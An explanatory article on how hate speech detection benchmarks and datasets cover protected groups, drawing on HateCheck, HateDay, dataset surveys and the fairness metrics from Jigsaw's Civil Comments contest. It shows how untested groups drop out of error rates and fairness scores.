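The 11 harmless tests are meant to catch detectors that rely on crude rules, such as flagging every sentence that contains a swear word. Röttger and colleagues built most of them by changing hateful sentences slightly to make them harmless, such as turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants".

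Three of these tests direct hostility at targets other than protected groups. One contains 65 complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." Another has 65 attacks on individuals that mention no protected group, including "I will hurt you." The third, F24, has 62 attacks on groups outside the protected list, including "Artists are parasites to our society" and "Death to all capitalists." HateCheck labels all 192 sentences non-hateful.

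The list of protected characteristics therefore affects a detector's score, because the detector makes an error if it fails to flag an attack on a listed group or flags an attack on an unlisted one. Adding a group to the list or removing it would reverse the correct answer for the same sentence.

HateCheck's non-hateful label for "Death to all capitalists" is debatable even under its own sources. Article 21 of the EU Charter covers both political opinion and property, neither of which is on HateCheck's list of protected characteristics. A benchmark that followed the Charter more closely might have to label the sentence as hateful if "capitalists" means people who believe in capitalism. The Charter's reference to property might also apply if the word means people who own capital.

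A platform might also want to remove the sentence whatever its hate speech policy says, because it calls for people's deaths. In the original experiments, one classifier wrongly flagged 40 of the 62 attacks on unprotected groups, a second flagged 25, and Jigsaw's Perspective flagged 23. A fourth system, which rarely flagged anything, got all but one right. Flagging these attacks is an error under Röttger and colleagues' definition of hate speech, but it is not necessarily a bad moderation decision, because deciding what to take down is a broader task than identifying hate speech.

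HateCheck's harmless tests penalise detectors for flagging insults to unprotected groups, but no test penalises them for missing hate against protected groups outside the seven. A detector that flagged hostile sentences only when they mentioned one of the seven groups, by name or by a slur, would catch "Muslims are scum" and correctly ignore the insult to artists. It would also miss "Jews are scum" and "Pensioners are scum", which are both hateful under HateCheck's definition, but its score would not drop because HateCheck contains neither sentence.

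I doubt anyone would build such a crude detector on purpose, but a classifier could come to behave the same way if a developer repeatedly adjusted it to improve its HateCheck score. Röttger and colleagues suggest using sentences like theirs as extra training data, but warn that this may introduce new biases.

### The 2021 results by group

Röttger and colleagues tested four detectors and published the results in 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a language-processing network that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained one on the Davidson tweets and the other on 99,996 tweets published by Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues in 2018. The other two were commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. All four are too old to show what detectors can do now, but their results are still a good example of what testing by group can reveal.

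The table gives the percentage of the 421 template sentences that each detector labelled correctly for each group.

| Group | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
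| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

Each score combines missed attacks with false alarms, but false alarms alone can't explain the Davidson model's low score for women. The model got 274 of the 421 sentences wrong. Only 96 of the 421 are harmless, so it must have missed at least 178 of the 325 attacks on women, or 55%.

The model trained on the Founta tweets was weak on a different group, disabled people. It scored 37.1% on them and, by the same arithmetic, missed at least 52% of the attacks on them, even though the Founta dataset's definition of hate speech names disability. The Davidson dataset's definition names no characteristics, yet the model trained on those tweets scored 71.0% on disabled people. Naming a characteristic in the definition evidently did not ensure that a model would learn to recognise attacks based on it.

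The usual way of testing would not have shown that one model was failing women and the other disabled people. The researchers also scored each model on tweets held back from its own dataset, using a measure that averages performance on hateful and harmless texts, and the two models scored almost the same, at 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100.

HateCheck cannot show why the models failed, because it only compares their predictions with the correct labels. But the two models had the same design and were trained on different tweets, so Röttger and colleagues reasonably suspected the training data.

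Perspective scored about 80% for every group. A detector that flagged every sentence as hateful would score 77.2%, because each group has 325 hateful sentences and only 96 harmless ones. Across the whole suite, Perspective correctly labelled 89.5% of hateful sentences but only 48.2% of harmless ones. It flagged nearly half of the positive statements, such as "I love [group]", and 96% of those that negate a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die." Its similar scores mean that it made errors at a similar overall rate for each group, and many of those errors were false alarms.

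SiftNinja's scores were also similar across groups, but because it missed 91% of the hateful sentences in the suite. It scored 23.0% on women and on disabled people, while a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 22.8% on each group.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* still found a gap for women, though a smaller one, in two of the four language models it tested in September 2026.

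### What a good score proves

A HateCheck test can show whether a detector has a particular weakness, but not whether it handles hate speech well in general. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power", and say that claiming more from HateCheck scores would be a misuse of the suite. They recommend using it alongside real hate speech, not as a replacement.

*HateCheck* suggests that future researchers add more protected groups, combinations of characteristics, more slurs, the language of particular online communities, and stereotypes specific to one group, such as misogynistic ones. Later suites built on this design include *SEAHateCheck* and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapted most of the tests to ten languages.

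Readers can easily miss these warnings when a HateCheck result is reduced to a single number. Röttger argues in his thesis that overall accuracy hides serious weaknesses, and he designed the suite to break performance down. Yet later studies often report one HateCheck score per detector, such as the 0.98 that Paschalides and colleagues reported for GPT-6 Sol. Breaking that score down by group would show whether the model's few mistakes were mainly in sentences about one group, such as women or immigrants. HateCheck has no sentences about Sikhs or pensioners, so testing how the model treats them would require writing new ones.

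## Which groups the datasets cover, and who is attacked in practice

HateCheck tests a fixed set of seven groups, while the mix of targets varies between datasets of real posts. A review of 492 datasets found that they concentrate on race, gender and religion. In a separate random sample of tweets from a single day, political groups were among the most common targets. But some definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks on people for their politics, and leaving those attacks out changes the ranking of targets.

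### Three ways a dataset can cover a group

Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, searched three academic databases for papers that introduced new datasets of hateful messages. They found 2,533 papers and kept 341, published between 2012 and March 2022, which introduced 492 datasets in 49 languages. Only 28% of these datasets are about hate speech specifically. The others deal with related problems such as cyberbullying, offensive language and toxicity.

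The review distinguishes three levels at which a dataset can cover a group:

- Conceptualised targets are the groups that the researchers name in their definition.
- Operationalised targets are the groups that they build into the dataset, for example by searching for posts about a group or by having annotators record which group each text attacks.
- Detected targets are the groups that the finished texts attack, whether or not the researchers planned it.

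Suppose a team defines hate speech as attacks based on race, gender or religion. To save money, it collects only tweets that contain insults for women, and some of these turn out to be attacks on left-wing politicians. The dataset then includes political attacks, which fall outside the definition, and may contain no attacks based on race or religion.

The difference matters to anyone who wants a separate score for each group. A dataset may contain attacks on Sikhs, but nobody can calculate a detector's error rate on those attacks until someone labels their target.

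### Race, gender and religion come first

The table shows how many of the 492 datasets name each characteristic. Many datasets name several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Target | Datasets | Share of all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% |
| Other, such as celebrities or students | 103 | 21% |
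| No target named | 178 | 36% |

The datasets rarely cover age, body image or social class, and disability also gets little attention. The range of targets has widened since 2017, as researchers in more countries have joined the field. By 2022 the datasets came from researchers in 59 countries, up from nine before 2017.

These shares probably overstate coverage. Yu and colleagues found it hard to tell from many papers whether a group appeared only in the definition or also in the sampling and labels, so they counted both cases for the full set of 492 datasets. Their categories are also broad. The review does not separate hatred of Muslims from hatred of other religious groups, so the share for religion would be 32% even if all 158 religion datasets were about Muslims.

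Some of the datasets that name no target don't need to. A study of cyberbullying, for example, might be about insults between classmates. *Hate Speech Criteria* also accepts leaving the targets open when researchers want to learn which groups annotators regard as victims. But a developer who trains a hate speech detector on a dataset that names no target can't easily find out which groups it covers.

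The most common target also differs by language. It is race in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones and in those that mix Hindi with English, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. A company that compares its Spanish detector with its Arabic one may therefore be comparing performance on misogyny with performance on religious hatred. English accounts for 61% of the datasets and Arabic, the next most common language, for 8%.

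### Fifteen datasets and their definitions

Yu and colleagues then examined 15 widely cited English datasets, including the Davidson and Founta tweets. Only three had sampling or labels that exactly matched the groups in their definitions of hate speech. Seven named groups in their definitions but did not label which group each text attacked. Two covered more groups than their definitions named, and three named no groups.

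For many of the seven, annotators were told about the protected groups but asked only whether each text was hateful. Yu and colleagues suspect the reason was cost, because recording the target takes extra time and most detectors only have to give a yes-or-no answer. One of the two broader datasets was originally meant for studying hostility towards immigrants, but so many of the posts were about politicians that they were added as a target.

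Yu and colleagues searched the texts labelled hateful for keywords in 11 categories to find out which groups the texts attacked. Across all 15 datasets, 22% of these texts contained a keyword for gender, 9% for race, 9% for disability, 8% for sexuality, 7% for politics, 4% for religion and 2% for age. Another 35% contained none of the keywords. In datasets whose makers had named their targets, each category they had not named accounted for between 1% and 16% of the hateful texts.

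Groups that a dataset named only in its definition were often scarce in its texts. The Founta dataset's definition names disability, but only about 1% of its hateful tweets contained disability keywords. This fits with how badly the model trained on those tweets did on HateCheck's test cases about disabled people.

In the Davidson tweets, however, having more examples of hate against a group did not guarantee better performance on that group. Disability keywords appeared in only about 3% of the hateful tweets, yet the model trained on this dataset did reasonably well on disabled people. Gender keywords appeared in 23%, but the model did worst on women. One possible reason is that annotators had labelled many other tweets containing insulting words for women as offensive rather than hateful, which would teach a model to treat those words as merely rude.

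### What the keywords miss

The keyword lists are crude. The list for age includes "karen", "hitler" and "veterans". The list for disability includes "libtard", an insult for American liberals, and several forms of "retard", which people use against almost anyone. These words may be why disability turned up more than twice as often as religion, although few researchers set out to study disability.

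Yu and colleagues checked the method by hand on 33 texts, three for each category. The keywords had identified the right target in 21 of them (64%), but with so few texts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. The paper reports an average precision across categories of 68%. The keywords did worst on age and body image, the categories where readers would most want to know whether the datasets contain any examples.

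They did not measure recall, the share of attacks on a group that the keywords catch. One of the 15 datasets allows a rough estimate, because it consists entirely of sexist tweets. The keywords found a gender term in 60% of these tweets and no target at all in 36%. Sexism can be phrased as a patronising compliment, which a list of insults will not pick up. The 35% of texts with no detected target therefore probably include many attacks on groups, as well as insults unrelated to any group.

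The comparison of definitions with labels is more reliable than the keyword results because three researchers read the 15 papers and settled their disagreements by discussion. However, those 15 datasets are famous and may not be typical of all 492.

### Newer surveys and datasets

No later survey appears to have repeated the count of targets. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets in 36 languages, but focused on how researchers made them. It found that 17% of the datasets came with no definition and 53% reused an earlier one, so an omission in a popular definition can spread to later datasets. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) sorts its datasets by language.

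Few researchers compare their definitions with the rules that platforms and courts apply. *HatePRISM* (2025) examined 38 dataset papers. About two-thirds gave a clear definition of hate speech, but only 16% had checked it against national regulation, and only three papers referred to any platform's rules.

Some newer benchmarks cover many more groups. HateBenchSet, the collection of machine-written texts used in *HateBench*, covers 34 groups, according to *PersonaHate* (2026). It has 7,838 texts, or about 230 per group. Groups are much less evenly represented in the older HateXplain, which consists of real posts. Its three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled examples, while its ten rarest together account for 2.7%, or about three examples per group in every 1,000.

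*SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests detectors on hostile arguments worded to stay within platform rules, covers 28 groups with at least 20 texts each. Twenty texts are enough to show that a detector fails badly on a group, but too few to measure its miss rate precisely. If a detector missed two out of 20 texts about a group, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 30%.

### A random sample of one day on Twitter

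Datasets like these cannot show which groups people attack most often, because researchers usually search for hate speech. Keyword search was the most common method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, who found it in 73 of the 135 datasets. A researcher who searches for slurs against Black people will end up with a dataset about race.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used random sampling to build *HateDay*, a dataset of 240,000 tweets. They started with all the public tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on September 21, 2022. Another team had collected these tweets, about 375 million, roughly ten minutes after people posted them. After removing retweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and another 20,000 for each of four countries whose users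 tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. For hateful tweets, they also described the target in their own words, so a group could appear in the results even if the researchers had not thought of it.

Across the 12 samples, an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

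### Who the hateful tweets attacked

Political, racial and gender groups were the most common targets overall, but the samples differed a great deal:

- In India, 41% of hateful tweets were about religion, and most of these attacked Muslims. India was also the only place where annotators found hatred based on caste.
- In the United States, political hate was among the most common kinds.
- In Nigeria, political hate was less common.
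- In Kenya, none of the hateful tweets were about religion.

Politics was the target of 66% of the hateful tweets in German, the highest share in any sample. It was also a common target in English, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. It was less common in Turkish and absent from the Arabic sample.

Tonneau and colleagues compared these shares with the targets of existing datasets, using Yu and colleagues' figures for each language. In eight of the 12 samples, politics made up a much larger share of real hate than of the datasets. Gender was also often under-represented in the datasets, though by less, and religion tended to be over-represented.

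The results for Arabic depend heavily on how tweets are collected and labeled. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) sorted the targets of 6,036 offensive tweets, and the largest category, at 28.76%, was "political ideology, sports, etc.", which would include fans insulting a rival football club. Gender accounted for only 0.30%, or 21 labels. HateDay found no political hate in Arabic, but it used a random sample, excluded tweets that were merely offensive, and at typical rates would have had only about a hundred hateful tweets to examine.

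HateDay groups age, disability, caste, occupation and social class as "Other" because they were so rare in its data. The groups that datasets neglect are therefore not always the ones that people attack most. Random sampling is also a very inefficient way to study rarely attacked groups. If 1% of hateful tweets attacked older people, annotators would have to read about 1.4 million tweets to find 100 examples.

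### How much depends on counting politics

HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but HateCheck's definition would not. Political hate is one of HateDay's main findings partly because HateDay uses a definition that includes it.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same day, used a narrower definition. It drew random samples of 30,000 tweets for each language and country and labelled them according to Twitter's policy at the time. The definition covered groups based on race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and did not mention politics. Under this definition, the most common targets were racial, ethnic and national groups, followed by groups based on gender.

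The share of hateful tweets also fell. In the follow-up, it averaged 0.29% across the eight languages. The German share dropped from 1.0% to 0.25%, about as expected after removing political hate, which made up two-thirds of German hate. India's share dropped from 1.7% to about 0.6%. Removing political hate can't easily explain that drop, because the largest target in India was religion, which Twitter's policy covered. The follow-up may have applied the hateful label more strictly, since its lead author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

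Annotators also disagreed more than the headline figures suggest. In HateDay, all three annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, but they would often agree by chance because nearly all tweets are harmless. Annotators in the follow-up scored 0.50 on a measure that corrects for this, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Detectors on real tweets

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, the most popular free classifiers for each language, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They measured average precision, which scores how well a detector ranks hateful texts above the rest. They sorted the texts from the highest detector score to the lowest, calculated at each hateful text what share of the texts up to that point were hateful, and averaged those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

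Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. The table shows the best detector in each HateDay sample, with the 95% margin of error.

| Sample | Best detector | Average precision on HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Perspective | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | Perspective | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| French | Perspective | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| German | Free classifier | 19.3% ± 5.0 |
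| Indonesian | Perspective | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
| Turkish | Perspective (language not officially supported) | 6.5% ± 3.8 |
| India | Perspective | 42.9% ± 5.8 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 9.1% ± 6.1 |
| Nigeria | Free classifier | 30.9% ± 1.3 |
| United States | Perspective | 12.3% ± 3.4 |

Much of the drop in average precision from HateCheck to HateDay comes from how rare hate is on Twitter. A detector that ranks texts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts. In HateCheck's shared templates that share is 77%, so 87.2% is not much better than guessing. In HateDay it is about 0.7%, so 9.4% is more than ten times what guessing would score.

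The low score still describes a real problem, because a platform has to deal with the mix of tweets it gets. If 140 of 20,000 tweets are hateful, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 126 hateful tweets and 397 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. The same detector would score very well on a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets.

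Many of the false alarms in HateDay were tweets that were rude but attacked no group. On average, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample were merely offensive. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hateful words. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones, or 5.1 million tweets a day for English alone.

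The detectors tested in HateDay are now old, and the language models were small even at the time. The follow-up study added GPT-5.1, a much stronger model that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-5.1 flagged a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues looked at the hateful tweets that detectors did not score in their top 1%. Political attacks were over-represented among these misses in ten of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in seven. Religion was under-represented in ten and race in eight. Datasets also tended to neglect politics and gender, so this is some evidence that neglect leads to misses. But political hate may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Perspective's "Identity Attack" score, which they used, may also follow a definition that excludes insults to a party's supporters.

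### How the researchers measured alignment

Tonneau and colleagues also asked whether detectors do better where the datasets match real hate more closely. For each of the 12 samples, they calculated the share of existing datasets that cover each target, such as politics or religion, and each target's share of the hateful tweets in HateDay.

The first list for the languages came from Yu and colleagues. Tonneau and colleagues searched for datasets for India, Nigeria and Kenya themselves, and found five, four and two respectively. Religion, for example, gets 80% on India's list because four of the five Indian datasets cover it.

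They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists. If the first list is a₁, a₂ and so on, and the second is b₁, b₂ and so on, the formula is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no target in common. For example, a language might have datasets that are 20% about politics, 40% about gender and 40% about race, and hateful tweets that are 60% about politics, 20% about gender and 20% about race. The top of the fraction is then 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.28. The bottom is 0.60 × 0.66, or about 0.40, so the similarity is about 0.70.

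Finally, Tonneau and colleagues compared the 12 similarity scores with detection performance on HateDay. The correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation between the amount of labelled data and performance was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that covering the right targets may matter more than having more data.

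### Does better coverage cause better detection?

A correlation of 0.76 across 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. For the correlation with the amount of data, the interval is about −0.82 to 0.14, which is too wide to show that more data doesn't help.

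Even those intervals assume 12 independent points, but the English and American samples share the same datasets and detectors, so they come close to counting one case twice. Some of the points are also very uncertain. Kenya's depends on two datasets and 31 hateful tweets, so a third dataset or a few more tweets could change it a lot.

Other differences between the samples could produce the same pattern. Average precision tends to rise when hate is more common, and India had both the highest share of hateful tweets and the highest score. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the lower rates of hate in the English and American samples make those scores less reliable. Nigeria came fourth, but its best detector was trained on data labelled with partly the same definition and instructions as HateDay, which would help it whatever groups that data covered.

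Perspective is a bigger problem for Tonneau and colleagues' explanation, which is that detectors learn from academic datasets and so inherit their gaps. Perspective was the best detector in ten of the 12 samples, and it is a commercial product, which the paper contrasts with detectors developed in academia. If the correlation uses the best detector in each sample, as seems likely, most of its points describe a system that did not learn mainly from the datasets in the alignment score. Perspective's training data may have similar gaps, but HateDay provides no evidence about that.

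Political hate doesn't explain all the low scores either. Arabic had no political hate and Turkish had relatively little, yet they had two of the four lowest scores. German scored higher than both, even though two-thirds of its hate was political. Detectors are often worse in languages other than English and neighbouring European languages, which alone could explain the low scores for Arabic and Turkish.

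All the tweets also come from one platform and one day. That day was 11 days before the first round of a presidential election in Brazil, which may have increased the share of political hate in Portuguese. A different day could have produced different target shares, and therefore different alignment scores, even with the same datasets and detectors.

HateDay's result makes coverage a plausible explanation for better detection, and the pattern of missed tweets supports it, but both are far from proving it. HateDay compares 12 places that differ in many ways. To show that coverage causes better detection, researchers would have to change the targets in a detector's training data while keeping everything else the same.

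Even if the explanation is right, it applies mainly to groups that receive a large share of the hate, because small shares barely affect cosine similarity. Suppose 1% of hateful tweets in a language attack older people and no dataset covers them, but the datasets match the other targets almost perfectly. The language's alignment score would still be above 0.999, even though its detectors would have been trained without any examples of attacks on older people.

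## How fairness between groups is calculated, and why untested groups drop out

A fairness score summarises how evenly a detector treats different groups. All the common scores use a fixed list of groups, so errors on a group outside the list barely affect the result.

### Gaps between error rates

The simplest method is to work out the two error rates separately for each group g:

- FNR(g) = missed hateful texts about g ÷ all hateful texts about g
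- FPR(g) = wrongly flagged harmless texts about g ÷ all harmless texts about g

If a detector misses 30 of 100 hateful texts about Muslims and 10 of 100 about women, the gap in miss rates is 20 percentage points. When a test covers many groups, researchers often report only the largest gap between any two.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, proposed a summary that uses every group. It takes the difference between each group's rate and the rate for the whole test set, ignores the minus signs, and adds up the results:

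summed gap = |FNR − FNR(1)| + |FNR − FNR(2)| + |FNR − FNR(3)| + …

The same formula works for false positives. A sum of zero means that every group has the same error rate.

The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, were mainly worried about false alarms. Their early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In their training data, which came from Wikipedia discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. To measure the problem, they put about 50 identity terms into templates and produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the most affected terms. The summed gap fell by 29% for false positives and 16% for false negatives, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce either. (The published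 totals are too large for a single model, perhaps because they combine ten training runs, so only the comparison is meaningful.)

Dixon and colleagues included the terms "elderly", "deaf" and "Sikh", which HateCheck lacks, but not "immigrant" or "refugee". They acknowledged that their measure depends on researchers choosing the terms, and hoped to automate that step.

### Adding an eighth group

Suppose a detector misses 5% of the hate against each of seven groups and 40% of the hate against an eighth, such as older people. The table shows the detector's scores with and without the eighth group, assuming the test has the same number of hateful texts about each group.

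| Measure | Seven groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 5% | 9.4% |
| Largest gap between two groups | 0 points | 35 points |
| Summed gap | 0 points | 61.25 points |

With seven groups, each group's rate equals the overall rate of 5%, so the gaps add up to zero. Adding an eighth group with a rate of 40% raises the overall rate to (7 × 5 + 40) ÷ 8 = 9.375%. Each of the first seven groups is now 4.375 points below the overall rate, or 30.625 points in total, and the eighth is 30.625 points above it. The gaps add up to 61.25 points.

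The detector is the same in both columns. A developer who tested only the first seven groups could truthfully report no gap at all.

When groups have equal numbers of texts, adding a group can never reduce the summed gap, and leaves it unchanged if the new group's error rate equals the old average. The largest gap cannot shrink either. A team that tests 30 groups will therefore usually report a worse figure on either measure than a team that tests the same detector on seven of them. Dividing the summed gap by the number of groups makes lists of different lengths easier to compare, but the result still doesn't cover groups that neither team tested.

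### Three scores that need no threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold at which a platform flags a text, so a gap between groups at one threshold may disappear at another. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by comparing the raw scores. Its measures use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

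They calculate three AUCs for each group. "Background" means all the texts that don't mention the group.

| Measure | Toxic texts | Non-toxic texts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The detector confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the group | False alarms about the group |
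| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Background | Missed attacks on the group |

An early version of Perspective shows why one AUC is not enough. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its Subgroup AUC was 0.98, meaning the model separated toxic sentences from harmless ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, because the model scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" above toxic sentences without the word more often than not. Any threshold low enough to catch most toxic sentences would therefore also have flagged many harmless ones about gay people.

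These measures also require a list of groups. If nobody labels mentions of older people, comments about them stay in the data but count as background for every other group. Suppose 1% of the toxic background comments attack older people and the detector scores them all zero. That can lower the BPSN AUC for Muslims by at most 0.01, and the drop would look like a slight problem with comments about Muslims.

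### Excess error within identical templates

*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, by Wenchang Wang and Yue Song, compares groups only on HateCheck's shared templates, where nothing but the group's name changes. For each template, it takes the group's error (1 if the detector got the sentence wrong, 0 if it got it right), subtracts the average error of the other groups, and then averages the result over all the templates:

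excess error of g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other groups)

If a detector misses "I hate women" but catches the same sentence about the other six HateCheck groups, that template adds 1 to the total for women before averaging. If it also misses the version about immigrants, the template adds 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing.

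Controlling for the template can considerably change the measured gaps between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that gaps in missed hate mostly remained, but gaps in false alarms mostly shrank, partly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups.

The excess errors always add up to zero across the groups in a test, so the measure only compares groups with each other. Even a detector that misses every hateful sentence has an excess error of zero for each group. In the eight-group example, the excess error for older people would be 35 points. If the test left them out, every remaining group's excess error would be zero, as with the other measures.

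### How many examples a group needs

A test set can include a group but have too few examples for a useful result. If a detector's true miss rate for that group is r, the chance that it catches all of n independent hateful texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 14% and 20 texts, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect result on 20 hateful texts is therefore compatible with a detector that misses about one in seven.

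To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 5% of hate against a group, researchers need to test it on 59 hateful texts about that group and find no misses. To show that it misses no more than 1%, they need 299. Comparing two groups takes more texts. If a detector misses 5% of hate against one group and 10% against another, researchers need roughly 430 hateful texts about each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

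Many researchers therefore set a minimum number of examples and leave out any group below it. A Google tutorial on measuring fairness explains the problem with keeping these groups. Its margins of error for some religious groups were too wide to tell whether the detector really treated them differently.

But a small sample can still show that a detector misses many attacks. If it missed 8 of 20 attacks on older people, its true miss rate would probably be at least 19%. A rule that required 50 examples would exclude this result. It would be better to publish the result with its margin of error, or at least to list the group as "not measured".

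### Which Civil Comments identities counted in Jigsaw's contest

In 2019, Jigsaw ran a public contest to build toxicity detectors with less bias against particular groups. The contest's data came from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw slides published by the conference organiser Data Council.

In the dataset Borkan and colleagues describe, raters scored about 1.8 million comments for toxicity and also recorded which identities appeared in 450,000 of them. They chose from 24 options in five categories: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. (The paper's printed list has 23 because it omits Asian people, although the paper reports results for them.) There was no option for age or immigration status. Borkan and colleagues called the list "not comprehensive" and said they wanted identities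 that raters could recognise reliably and that would appear often enough to measure.

Only identities with more than 500 examples in the contest's test data counted towards the score. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the two test sets had 97,320 comments each, so a group had to appear in more than about one comment in 390. Nine of the 24 identities passed. *MAFIA* (2024), a paper on reducing bias in language models, gives their counts:

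| Identity in the score | Comments in the test data |
|---|---|
| Female | 5,155 |
| Male | 4,386 |
| Christian | 4,226 |
| White | 2,452 |
| Muslim | 2,040 |
| Black | 1,519 |
| Gay or lesbian | 1,065 |
| Jewish | 835 |
| Psychiatric or mental illness | 511 |

The other 15 options did not count. They included transgender, bisexual, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, Asian and Latino people, and people with physical or intellectual disabilities. Of the 1.8 million training comments, 2,499 were labelled as mentioning transgender people. At the same rate, the test data would have had about 270, well short of 500.

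Mental illness was the only disability in the score, and with 11 fewer comments it would have dropped out too. Men, white people and Christians passed easily because news commenters often mention them. The threshold therefore selected groups by how often commenters mention them, a poor guide to which groups most need testing. HateCheck tests detectors on trans people and immigrants, whom the contest left out, but neither HateCheck nor the contest covers age.

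The contest combined four numbers with equal weight, namely the AUC for all comments and an average over the nine identities for each of the three group AUCs:

score = ¼ × (overall AUC + M(Subgroup) + M(BPSN) + M(BNSP))

M is a power mean, a kind of average that gives extra weight to low values:

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) ÷ 9)^(−1/5)

If eight identities have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. Because a low score for one group reduces the power mean more, using it is a sensible way to stop a team from ignoring that group to do well on the rest. But if the ninth group has fewer than the required 500 comments, it is left out of the calculation. The power mean of the remaining eight is 0.95, so the team can't raise its score by improving the model's performance on the ninth.

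OpenAI still uses these nine identities in a benchmark that tests how well AI agents do in machine-learning contests. The benchmark's grading code, mlebench, rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs, so the results depend on a threshold of 0.5. Borkan and colleagues designed their measures to avoid depending on a threshold.

### Other lists and thresholds

Later researchers have used the same data or formulas with different lists of groups. *HateXplain* (2020) applies the contest's averages to ten communities in its own dataset, so its scores can't be compared directly with the contest's.

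*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for machine-learning models, uses eight identities from Civil Comments and splits the comments mentioning each into toxic and non-toxic, making 16 groups. It reports accuracy on the group where a model is least accurate. A standard model was right on 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. One of the eight identities, "other religions", combines several faiths too rare to test separately. Merging them keeps their comments in the test, but good results on one religion can hide bad results on another.

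The list of groups can also affect training. *WILDS* tried a method that gives extra weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on, and accuracy on the worst group rose to 70.0%. This method can only help groups that have labels.

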